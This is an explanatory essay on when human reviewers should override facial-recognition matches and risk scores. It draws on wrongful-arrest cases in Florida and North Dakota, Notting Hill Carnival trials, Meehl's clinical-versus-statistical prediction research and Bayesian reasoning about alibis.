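# Human override of absurd results from profiling systems

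## Profiling results, absurd errors and overrides

A profiling system scores, ranks or matches people using recorded data so that an authority can decide whom to act on. Police forces use such systems to look for suspects, courts and probation offices use them to estimate who will reoffend, and benefit agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate. Usually a person sees the result before anyone acts on it and can follow or override it. The case for overriding is clearest when the result is manifestly absurd, meaning that a checkable fact, and not just the reviewer's doubt, shows it to be impossible or nearly so.

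Sheriff's investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, had Jalil Richardson arrested after face-search software returned him as an 85% match for a man who sold a stolen car there in April 2025. Time cards recorded Richardson at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away, but he spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

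Police at London's Notting Hill Carnival handled a cruder mistake better. In August 2017 the Metropolitan Police put cameras on a van beside a main route into the festival and compared passing faces with a watchlist of more than 500 people they wanted to arrest or keep out. One alert matched a young woman with a balding male suspect. Officers dismissed obvious errors like this, and the people concerned never knew about them, according to *Don't Believe the Algorithm*, a 2018 Wall Street Journal essay on the trial.

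Much of the detail comes from Silkie Carlo, who observed the operation for the civil liberties group Liberty. In *Lifting The Lid On The Met's Notting Hill Facial Recognition Operation* (2017), she describes watching the screen for less than ten minutes and seeing two alerts, each of which matched a woman with a wanted man. The project leads told her that there had been around 35 false matches on the Sunday and that officers had stopped people over at least five of them. According to the Journal, the whole trial produced 96 alerts and one correct match. Even that match was useless, because the police had already dealt with the person between compiling the watchlist and the Carnival. Carlo says an arrest followed, but the force told Sky News, in *Police facial recognition trial led to 'erroneous arrest'* (2017), that officers had only stopped the person and that a radio check against the Police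 National Computer then resolved the matter.

The force had reason to expect these results. Days before the trial, the UK's Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles, wrote in *Metropolitan Police's use of Facial Recognition Technology at the Notting Hill Carnival* that face matching in large crowds had so far worked very poorly, and that the police needed to explain how they would deal with false matches.

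Live face matching is far better now. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 221 alerts at four sites around Notting Hill on 30 and 31 August 2026, the Carnival weekend, and officers confirmed only one as false. *Hundreds arrested, dozens of weapons seized at London's Notting Hill Carnival* (Bir, 2026) reported the force's first count, which was slightly lower at 214 alerts and 121 arrests. Matching a woman to a balding man would be very rare there today, but absurd results have other causes, most of which are harder to spot.

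### From output to action

The Jacksonville search and the Carnival van both produced a match, a finding that one person resembles another. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, which measures only likeness. In Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office described its score as a rating of "how similar the patterns are" in two photos, and added that image quality and the angle of the face can alter it. An 85% match therefore does not mean there is an 85% chance that the person is guilty, or even that he is the right man.

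A risk score estimates how likely a person is to break a rule, based on data about other people. In the process that Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes, software looks for statistical patterns that connect personal characteristics with an outcome, such as fraud, and scores each person by those patterns. The authority then selects people with high scores for closer scrutiny, fines or arrest. A person can score high even if nobody has seen them do anything suspicious.

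A rule-based flag need not use statistics. Someone writes a condition in advance, and the system flags every record that meets it. For example, it might flag every claimant whose declared income is below the employer's figure by more than a set amount.

Authorities usually use thresholds to decide what action to take on these outputs. The income rule contains its own threshold. Agencies typically divide risk scores into bands, each with its own level of supervision, so two people one point apart can be treated quite differently. Face-matching thresholds range from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, and the system disregards any similarity score below the threshold. The Metropolitan Police set the threshold at 0.64 throughout the 2026 deployments.

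Changing the match threshold trades one kind of error for another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software behind Britain's Police National Database on about 180,000 reference images. At a threshold of 0.9, searches for people who were not in the database produced no false candidates, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were in it. At 0.8, false candidates appeared in 0.04% of searches for white subjects and 5.5% of searches for Black subjects. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but those were all searches for people in the database. Without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database also returns a list of candidates, all of them wrong.

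Where to set the match threshold is a policy choice, and police forces have fought over it. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the uneven error rates in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access* cites police chiefs' documents showing that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

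### Overrides in two directions

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's result in one person's case, whereas a new threshold changes the results for everybody. Ruling out clears someone the system flagged or lowers that person's risk level, as the officers in the van did for the young woman. Ruling in flags someone the system passed over or raises a low score, as a probation officer might do after hearing a threat that no form records.

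British police using live facial recognition routinely have the chance to rule someone out. An operator assesses each alert and passes it to an officer on the street, who makes the final decision whether to approach the person, according to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*. In evidence on the UK Parliament's committee pages, the officer first decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage, and only then what action to take, if any. Officers can also drop a correct match at the later steps. At the four Notting Hill sites in 2026, officers took no action on about a third of the alerts, although nearly all of those alerts had identified the right person.

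The procedure has no such step for ruling someone in. The system discards scores below the threshold, and the police must immediately delete the biometric data of anyone it does not match, so a reviewer has no result to overrule. For example, the Police National Database software missed 8% of the people it should have matched at the stricter setting. An officer could add one of them to an inquiry only by knowing something independently, for instance by recognising the face. The harms also differ, because wrongly ruling someone out may let a culprit go, while wrongly ruling someone in puts a burden on a person the system had not flagged, based on one official's judgement.

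### What kind of fact an alibi is

Amnesty International draws a distinction that helps here, although its own examples come from benefit and tax offices and it does not discuss alibis. It separates risk profiling from what it calls factual individual indicators. If an employer reports one income and the employee declares another, the tax office has found a real discrepancy in one person's affairs, and Amnesty International accepts that the office may correct the return or ask for documents. Risk profiling instead calculates a likelihood from how "similar" people have behaved on aggregate. (Amnesty International wants governments to ban the latter in policing, social security and migration, whether or not a human takes the final decision. One can use the distinction without accepting the ban.)

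An alibi is the same kind of case as the mismatched tax return. A time card is direct evidence of where one man was during one shift. Statistics about men who look like him, or who share his age and record, cannot weaken it, because they are only indirect evidence of where he was. Anyone who disputes the card has to show that the card itself is unreliable, for example because somebody forged it or a colleague clocked in for him.

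The same test applies to the reasons that reviewers give. Suppose a reviewer clears a suspect because he has a steady job, a family and no criminal record. These facts may be true and may make guilt less likely, but they are the same kind of evidence that the profile uses, which is evidence about what people like him tend to do. They may already be included in a risk score. The reviewer has in effect made a second, informal risk profile and chosen it over the first.

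Face searches are hard to classify as risk profiling or not. Amnesty International does not count a suspect's description as risk profiling, because it starts from a concrete suspicion that a particular person committed a crime. That suspicion applies to the man in the surveillance video, but the man whose photograph the software returns has so far only been found to look like him.

### Three causes of absurd results

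Wrong or outdated data about individuals is another source of absurd results. In the case of the old warrant at the 2017 Carnival, the software found the right face, but the record behind it was out of date, and the officers could not have known this from the screen. By Carlo's account, the project leads counted the alert as a success, and only a query to a more current database showed that the person was no longer wanted. Rule-based flags are especially prone to this kind of error because they depend entirely on the record. Occasionally the error is obvious, as when a date of birth makes a benefit claimant 140 years old, but most wrong entries look plausible.

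Another cause is the lookalike match, a false positive in which the software flags someone who resembles the wanted person. Reviewers can catch the obvious errors by eye, and at the Carnival they did. But officers still stopped at least five people that Sunday over false matches, which suggests that the faces seemed similar enough to justify a stop. Sky News reports that the five were carrying identity documents, and these, rather than a second look at the picture, showed that the matches were wrong. Better software probably makes review by eye less useful here, because the remaining errors are the ones where two people really do look alike. The American Civil Liberties Union makes a similar point in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, quoted by Reason, which says an innocent candidate will "by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator."

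The remaining cause is a decisive fact that the system never received. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's example, the fact is a broken leg; in a face search, it may be a work shift, a hospital stay or a prison sentence. The software can process its data correctly and still return an impossible result, and nothing in the output shows that a fact is missing. Someone has to supply it, often the accused or a lawyer.

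These causes overlap. Richardson's case involved two of them, since the software returned a lookalike and the proof that he was the wrong man was in an employer's files. A reviewer can spot a gross mismatch of faces or the occasional impossible record from the output alone. But to catch a good lookalike, a plausible but outdated entry or a missing fact, someone has to call an outside source.

### A worked search

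How often should a reviewer expect a match to be wrong, before anyone has judged it? In an example with invented numbers, police have a picture of an unknown culprit and search a database of 10 million faces. The software wrongly matches one in every million innocent faces it compares, and it always finds the culprit if he is there. The police have no idea whether he is, so the example assumes a 50% chance.

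The search will produce about 10 false matches (10 million divided by one million) and, on average, half a true match. Two such searches would produce about 20 false matches and one true one, so a given match is right about one time in 21, or 5% of the time. If the police knew that the culprit was in the database, the figure would rise only to one in 11, or about 9%.

Most of the false matches result from the size of the database. With a database of 100,000 faces, the same software produces 0.2 false matches for every true one, so a match is right about 83% of the time.

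Whether one false match per million is realistic depends heavily on the threshold, the image and the person. The National Physical Laboratory's result for Black subjects at a threshold of 0.8 was very roughly one per three million comparisons, with mostly good photographs. The rate for live facial recognition in London is much lower. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 against a watchlist of about 17,000 people, and had 10 false alerts. That is about one per five billion comparisons. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true.

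That record doesn't apply to a search like the one in Jacksonville. The London cameras compare fresh images with a short list, mainly of custody photographs, and Reuters notes that stills from CCTV footage are not accurate enough to be included. The Jacksonville investigators started from surveillance footage. The databases also differ in size, which a similarity score does not reflect. The same two photographs can score 85% whether the software compared the culprit's face with ten thousand others or with ten million.

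## When one fact should outweigh the profile

Jalil Richardson's time cards were evidence about one man, set against the output of software that had compared a great many faces. The psychologist Paul Meehl worked out in the 1950s when a fact like that should win. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast. A formula can combine the facts, or an expert can weigh them in his head, which Meehl called the clinical method. He thought the formula was usually at least as good. But he didn't think it should always have its way, and he returned to the exceptions in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

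### The professor's broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the movies, and it gives Professor X a 0.90 chance of going tonight. Then the sociologist learns that Professor X has just broken his leg. The sensible forecast is now close to zero, whatever the equation gives. (The details vary from one telling to another. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, use a figure of .84 and put the professor in a hip cast.)

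Such a decisive fact is missing from the equation because researchers learn which facts matter from past cases, and it is too rare to appear in enough of them. If one person in 2,000 has a leg in plaster on a given Friday, a sample of 500 people has about a 78% chance of containing no broken legs, and one or two would be too few to estimate anything from. So the sociologist made no mistake in leaving it out.

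Even a fact this rare matters to the professor, and Grove and Meehl add that there may be many different facts of this kind, each rare, that together affect a sizable group. If there were 200 unrelated facts, each true of one person in 2,000, nearly one person in ten would have at least one.

### Testing an alibi

Meehl gave four reasons why it is safe to rely on the broken leg. It is an objective fact that anyone can check. It correlates almost perfectly with the outcome, since people who have just broken a leg hardly ever go to the movies. It doesn't interact with other traits, so it has much the same effect on everybody, young or old, sociable or shy. And the forecast doesn't depend on a doubtful theory, because everyone agrees what a broken leg does to walking.

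A time card is more objective than a mother's memory that her son was at home that evening, because the employer, the police and the defence can all inspect the card, but nobody else can inspect her memory.

A good alibi is more strongly correlated with innocence than the professor's broken leg is with missing the cinema. He could still get there on crutches, but nobody can hand over a stolen car in Jacksonville while working a shift in North Carolina. This holds only for crimes that require the culprit's presence. A time card does little to clear a man accused of ordering a robbery or filing a false claim online, because he could have done either from work.

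The rule that nobody can be in two places at once applies equally to a man with ten convictions and a man with none, and an alibi needs no theory beyond that rule. But the reliability of the record supporting the alibi can depend on the person. A shift supervisor who can edit the time cards has a weaker alibi than the people he supervises.

Meehl contrasts the broken leg with a therapist who wants to overrule the formula because of a theory about a patient, Jones. The therapist may well be perceptive, but the supposed fact is an interpretation that a colleague could dispute, and nobody has counted how often such patients behave as the theory predicts. The effect may also depend on other things about Jones, and the theory itself is in doubt. Grove and Meehl think parole boards and admissions committees are usually in the therapist's position when they claim to have found a broken leg. Meehl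 concluded that people should use their heads when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and should otherwise overrule the formula very seldom.

His conditions also make the test for a manifestly absurd result more precise. Besides being checkable, the contrary fact must rule out the result for anybody, on grounds that no one seriously disputes. A prison register showing that the suspect was locked up on the day of the burglary meets this test, while an officer's sense that he "doesn't seem the type" does not.

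Ruling someone in on a forecast is much harder to justify this way, because a physical fact can make an act impossible but hardly any fact makes a future act certain. A ticket in the professor's pocket would raise the chance that he goes to the movies, but he might still change his mind. So a probation officer who raises a low score will rarely have a fact as strong as a broken leg. For crimes already committed, ruling someone in is more like ruling someone out. A reliable record can show that a man was at the scene as firmly as it can show he was elsewhere, although being there does not make him guilty.

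### Experts against formulas

Meehl set the bar so high because experts had rarely beaten formulas. His 1954 book counted 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better, according to a passage quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By 1957 he had 27 studies, and the experts did better in none of them. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was in 8, and the remaining 64 were roughly ties. The eight studies that favoured the expert had nothing obvious in common.

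Some of the formulas were crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, giving one point for each factor in a man's favour. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points later committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

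In most of the 136 studies, the experts also had all the information that went into the formula, plus some private information that the formula's builders had not included. No study gave the formula more information than the expert. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) remarks that the results go against the common intuition that experts learn valuable things by dealing with people directly.

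Parole interviews in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978 are a discouraging example. The interviewers met each prisoner, had his file, and rated his prospects and his risk of future crime. Their ratings predicted none of the outcomes over the following year, and the largest correlation was .06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules was also weak, with a correlation of .22, but it predicted better than the interviewers did, according to Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*.

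Dawes and colleagues mention exceptions, mostly in medicine. In one 1989 study, a doctor who had examined intensive-care patients predicted better than a standard scoring system did. The doctor may have noticed useful information that the system lacked. But a later version of the system predicted better than doctors which patients would survive to leave hospital.

Grove and Meehl use this record to argue that most overrides are mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer and a formula agree on 800. They are right or wrong together on those, so any difference in accuracy comes from the other 200. If the reviewer were right in more than half of the 200, the reviewer would be more accurate overall. Experts are seldom more accurate than formulas, so they must tend to be wrong when they disagree with one.

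This is a little too strong. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a tie if the gap between the experts and the formula was smaller than that between 50% and 60% correct, so experts may have been modestly better in some ties. Many of the experts were also making their own forecasts rather than correcting a result they had seen. Dawes and colleagues found only a few tests in which people knew the formula's prediction and were free to improve on it, but in those tests they did worse than the formula alone. In one, researchers told people that a simple rule picked baseball's most valuable player correctly 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less.

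Overrides that do poorly on average can still include some good ones, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Suppose that 20 of the 200 disagreements involve real broken legs, and the reviewer gets 19 of them right. In the other 180, the reviewer has weighed the same facts differently and is right 71 times to the formula's 109. If both are right in 600 of the cases where they agree, the formula scores 71% overall and the reviewer 69%. A reviewer who overruled the formula only for broken legs would score 72.8%. But if managers discouraged only those overrides and the reviewer kept making the others, the score would fall to 67.2%. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts should learn to set a high threshold for overruling the formula, if research supports this. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it.

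People who overrule a profile in ordinary cases tend to do worse partly because their judgment is inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had ratings from 29 clinicians who used personality-test profiles to tell psychosis from neurosis. He fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings, and every formula predicted the diagnosis better than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians varied in how they weighted the test scores from case to case, while each formula applied its clinician's weights the same way every time.

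A fact can also seem more special than it is. When the University of Oregon's psychology department planned to automatically reject applicants who scored below a cutoff, Robyn Dawes secretly gave his colleagues some applicants to rate who fell below it but had a particular strength. None were rated highly enough to have any chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cutoff had a comparable strength. A suspect's steady job is similar, since plenty of other suspects have one.

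### How far the evidence should move a reviewer

Meehl's conditions pick out facts that settle a case. Most evidence only shifts it, and Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the size of the shift:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The odds of guilt are the chance that the suspect is guilty divided by the chance that he isn't, so a 60% chance of guilt means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if he is guilty divided by the chance of seeing it if he is innocent.

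Suppose detectives are 60% sure a suspect is guilty when his employer produces a time card showing he was at work during the crime. They judge the card 250 times likelier if he is innocent than if he is guilty, a likelihood ratio of 1/250. The odds of guilt fall from 1.5 to 0.006, or about a 0.6% chance. If instead the only new evidence is a relative who says he was at home, the odds fall much less. Relatives of guilty people say this too, so the detectives judge the statement only twice as likely if he is innocent. The odds fall to 0.75, or about a 43% chance of guilt, so he is more likely innocent than guilty, but the match is not absurd.

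The calculation uses both the earlier suspicion and the new fact. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that a rational decision maker with private information should combine it with a predictive model's prediction. In the extreme case of the broken leg, the private information is so strong that the prediction adds almost nothing.

The starting figure matters, and it is easy to get wrong. In the earlier example of a search through 10 million faces, a match was right only about 5% of the time. Starting from that figure, even the relative's word would lower the chance of guilt to 2.6%. But if the detectives were already 99% sure for other good reasons, the time card would still leave a 28% chance of guilt. They would then have two strong but contradictory pieces of evidence and would need to find out which was wrong.

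Evidence also has to be independent before anyone multiplies it. Two brothers who have agreed on a story do not cut the odds twice.

### When a solid alibi is less than solid

The 250 in the example is a judgement, and it can easily be too high. If an innocent man with this job has a 50% chance of being on the clock at the hour of the crime, and a guilty man has a 0.2% chance of having a card that wrongly shows him at work, dividing the first by the second gives 250. The result depends almost entirely on the 0.2%, which nobody can look up.

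The time card could be false, and the share of all time cards that are false understates this risk, because a guilty man has a motive that most workers lack. If one guilty man in 20 could get a colleague to clock in for him, an innocent man would be only 10 times as likely as a guilty one to have such a card, and the chance of guilt would be 13% instead of 0.6%.

A computer login has a different weakness, since it shows that someone used the account but not who. Suppose several colleagues know the password. The detectives might expect to see activity 80% of the time if the suspect was at his desk as usual, and 40% of the time if he was out committing the crime. The login is then twice as likely if he is innocent, which makes it no stronger as evidence than the relative's word.

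Even a perfect time card does less to clear a suspect if nobody knows when the crime took place. Suppose a house was burgled between noon and eight in the evening, and the suspect's shift ended at five. If the burglary was equally likely at any hour, there are three chances in eight that it happened after he left. The card is then only about 2.7 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty, and the chance of guilt is still 36%. Richardson was 400 miles away, a drive of about six hours, so his shift also ruled him out for several hours before and after it.

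| Evidence | Times likelier if innocent | Chance of guilt, starting at 60% | Chance of guilt, starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound time card | 250 | 0.6% | 28% |
| Time card that 1 guilty man in 20 could fake | 10 | 13% | 91% |
| Perfect card covering 5 of the 8 possible hours | 2.7 | 36% | 97% |
| Shared login | 2 | 43% | 98% |
| Relative's word | 2 | 43% | 98% |

These numbers are invented, and no detective could justify their exact values. They are useful mainly for showing the need to ask how likely a guilty person would be to have the same evidence.

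### One person and the group

Some people object to the whole approach because a group frequency can't show with certainty what one person will do. Meehl's book quoted a strong version of this objection, written by the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1942. Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, that delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not, depending on the pattern of his own life.

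For a crime that has already happened, Allport is right that the suspect either did it or didn't. The 60% describes what the detectives know, and they have to decide what to do before they know more. Grove and Meehl answer the objection with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. He can choose a revolver with one live round in its six chambers or one with five. He will play only once, so there is no group to average over, but he would be foolish not to care which revolver he picks.

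They take one version of the objection more seriously, which is that everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Meehl used himself as an example. A 75-year-old man has a certain chance of dying within the year. That chance rises if he has a damaged heart valve and falls again if he also walks five miles a day. Each figure is correct for its own group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that has enough cases to give a stable rate, but there is no clear point at which a rate becomes stable.

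An alibi mostly avoids this difficulty. The relevant group is men who resemble the culprit but were at work 400 miles away at the time, and we can tell without counting cases that almost none of them committed the crime.

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but calls the contest a rigged game, because Meehl judged both sides by their average success. Meehl also limited the contest to questions with a few possible answers and gave both sides the same recorded data. Under these rules, people with the same data must get the same forecast, and the best forecast depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them.

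The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If 60 of 100 people with identical records will reoffend, forecasting a 0.6 chance for everyone scores 0.24, and forecasting 0.9 scores 0.33. The best single number is 0.6, the group's rate. Recht concludes that statistical rules win "almost by definition". He calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of metric has already determined the best method.

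His argument explains why nobody can beat an ideal formula under these rules, but not why experts so often failed to beat a poor one. Burgess's tally gave all 21 factors equal weight, which was surely not ideal, so no definition guaranteed that it would do as well as prison psychiatrists.

The argument also does not count against an override based on an alibi. It applies to people with the same data, and a man whose time card never reached the system differs from the rest of his group. A reviewer who lowers his figure from 60% to 0.6% will usually improve the average score as well. Meehl allowed such exceptions, provided that someone checked their success rate, as with any other forecast.

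Recht is more convincing when he says that averages leave things out. Judges and doctors often consider benefits that the scoring ignores, and the effect on the person concerned matters more to him than the effect on the average. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) similarly criticizes the medical studies for comparing predictions of illness without covering everything that matters for patients' welfare. Two methods with the same hit rate can also make very different mistakes. Jailing an innocent man for 86 days is far worse than spending an hour on a phone call to a guilty man's employer. This is a good reason to let officials weigh the consequences of a forecast, but it does not make their own forecasts more accurate.

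### Alternatives to free discretion

An agency can build stop items into the formula to catch broken-leg cases without allowing every other kind of override. A stop item is a fact chosen in advance that halts the usual calculation. It may settle the result or send the case to a person. The movie equation could include an instruction to ignore the score of anyone who cannot walk. A face search could check each candidate against prison and death records before it returns a name. Everyone with the same fact then gets the same treatment, and the agency can count how often each item leads to the right result.

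Dawes and colleagues recommend something similar for whatever else reviewers think they notice. They would add it to the model, even if it is only how much an interviewer liked someone, and test whether it predicts anything. This works for common observations but not for a broken leg, because there are too few past cases to estimate a weight, so a stop item has to rest on common knowledge. Meehl's four conditions are a good guide to which facts qualify.

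Stop items work only if someone thinks of them beforehand and has the data. It is easy to connect a prison register to a police system but hard to connect the shift records of every private employer, and no list of stop items would have included Richardson's shift records.

The other approach leaves reviewers free to override but has them record how confident they are each time, so that the agency can compare their confidence with what happened. Meehl ended his 1954 book by arguing that when a clinician says this case is different, or that he is surer this time, the only rational response is to study how often he is right when he says so. If reviewers are right in 95% of the overrides they call certain and in half of those they call probable, the agency knows which to trust. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a statistical test with a similar purpose,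 which checks whether a reviewer's forecasts still track outcomes among people whose recorded data are the same. If they do, the reviewer may have information that the model lacks.

Confidence is a poor guide until someone has checked it. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026), written by two employees of the accounting-software company Docyt, examined 541,621 decisions by bookkeepers who confirmed or corrected an AI system's entries. Among bookkeepers who rarely changed their own decisions, one group's corrections survived later review by colleagues 99.2% of the time and another's only 5.2%. A measure based on speed and consistency rated the second group as more expert. Sinha and Pandey sorted the groups by survival rate, so a gap was inevitable, and they measured how decisively people behaved without asking how sure they felt. Even so, a manager who judged by that behaviour alone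 would have trusted the group whose corrections rarely survived.

Police would find this kind of check harder than bookkeepers do, because another bookkeeper can look at the same transaction later. When a reviewer clears a suspect and the investigation moves on, nobody may ever learn whether the suspect was guilty, so a mistaken override can stay recorded as a success.

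## Clearing a suspect who has an alibi

Jalil Richardson's employer had his time cards, and evidence like that should outweigh any match. He still spent 33 days in a North Carolina jail and then 53 in Jacksonville, and he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children, according to Reason. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* reported that he went free after his attorney supplied the timesheets. Richardson told the station that nobody had contacted him beforehand "to see if I was even in Florida". Nobody called his employer either, although months passed between the stolen car changing hands in April 2025 and his arrest in early 2026.

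The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had also run the search in an earlier case, which is much better documented. In August 2024 a deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose *First Amended Complaint* (2026) traces the case from the restaurant's cameras to the day prosecutors dropped it. The complaint is one side's account, but it draws on police reports and the warrant application, and it shows who could have checked Dillon's whereabouts at each step.

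### From a video to a name

A face search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The probe image in Dillon's case was poor. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in the Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe these photographs were used in the search, although the police had the video itself.

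At this point the police have no suspect whose alibi they could check, but they can look for the culprit in other ways. In this case, the man collected a meal without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app, which would normally leave a card number, phone number or email address. The restaurant's manager also knew him as a regular customer, so older footage might have shown his face better. The lawyers believe the police never asked for the order records or looked at the older footage.

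A probe image can also show the wrong person. In April and May 2025 a woman used fake IDs to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photo from one of the IDs, and the software returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in March 2026 that they had "assumed wrongly", according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He pointed out that the person using a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it, so even a correct match to the ID would not have shown who was in the bank. The detectives could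 have avoided this mistake by asking West Fargo which pictures it had used.

The software then returns a list of candidates. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) identifies the Florida system that found Dillon as the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System. It held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one false match per million, searching them all would return nearly 40 wrong faces.

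An analyst may then decide which candidates to pass on. Here Sergeant James Walters of the sheriff's office sent one name to the Jacksonville Beach police, whose investigator recorded it in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features". Dillon's lawyers believe Walters didn't warn the police that this was only a lead, or tell them how many other candidates there were or how they had scored. An analyst can't easily find out where a stranger was six weeks ago, but can usually find an address from a name, and it would take a minute to add that the candidate lives 300 miles away.

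The investigator, Scott O'Connell, called Dillon that same afternoon. By Dillon's account, O'Connell said he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon replied that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose from skin cancer. He also said he would cooperate with a visit from his local police. When he called them about the conversation, an employee told him it sounded like a hoax, and someone at O'Connell's own department thought it sounded like a scam.

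The call was the best chance to clear Dillon. A denial alone is weak evidence, but Dillon also gave O'Connell facts he could check. O'Connell could have looked for the scar in the footage, although a blurred picture might not show it. Since Dillon was willing to cooperate, O'Connell could also have asked him for his phone's location history and his bank transactions from that night. According to the complaint, O'Connell did none of this and left the call out of his file.

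O'Connell did make one useful check in January 2024, when he asked whether licence plate readers had recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident or the days either side. They had no record of either vehicle anywhere in the county. This is fairly weak evidence, since Dillon could have borrowed a car or used roads without cameras. But a sighting would have been strong evidence against him, so by Bayes' rule the lack of one had to count at least slightly in his favour. O'Connell did not mention the search when he applied for a warrant.

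### A lineup built around a lookalike

O'Connell's next step was a photo lineup, in which a witness looks at the suspect's picture among several "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. A lineup can be good evidence when the police found the suspect through something other than his appearance, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him out adds new evidence.

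This reasoning fails after a face search. The search returned the suspect because he looks like the culprit. The police then choose fillers who look like the suspect, so the fillers will usually resemble the culprit less than he does. A witness with a good memory of the culprit's face may therefore pick an innocent suspect because he is the closest likeness in the lineup. The software match and the witness's identification then rest on the same resemblance, but the police count them as separate evidence.

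In the earlier example of a search through 10 million faces, a match was right about 5% of the time. Suppose the matched suspect's photograph is then shown in a lineup with five fillers. Witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time when he is in the lineup, and pick somebody 60% of the time when he isn't. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, he gets a sixth of those mistaken picks, or 10%. A pick is then eight times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, and it raises the chance of guilt from 5% to 29%. But if an innocent suspect looks enough like the culprit to be picked 50% of the time, a pick is only 1.6 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance to about 7%, even though the witness may feel just as sure.

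Dillon's lineup had further weaknesses. On 10 January 2024 an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, first one at a time and then all together, which let her compare them and choose the closest. She wrote that she was 100% sure of Dillon. But she was recalling a night more than two months earlier, when she had been busy and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

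Above all, the manager knew the man as a regular whom she had seen several times before. Dillon lived about five hours away, so he could hardly have been one. If the customer was a regular, she had picked the wrong photograph. O'Connell accepted her choice without resolving the contradiction.

In Richardson's case, investigators showed a lineup to the witness and his brother, according to Reason. A second witness helps less than it seems to, because two people who remember the same face tend to make the same mistake. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face searches, and in more than half, a witness picked the lookalike from a lineup.

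To confirm a match, the police need evidence that doesn't depend on the face. An innocent lookalike is no more likely than any other innocent person to have paid for the meal, left a fingerprint on the stolen car or had his phone near the bank, so searching for such traces can expose a false match. Calling the suspect's employer can too. The call may alert a guilty man or embarrass an innocent one, but detectives can usually ask for attendance records without explaining why.

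### Warrant, arrest and extradition

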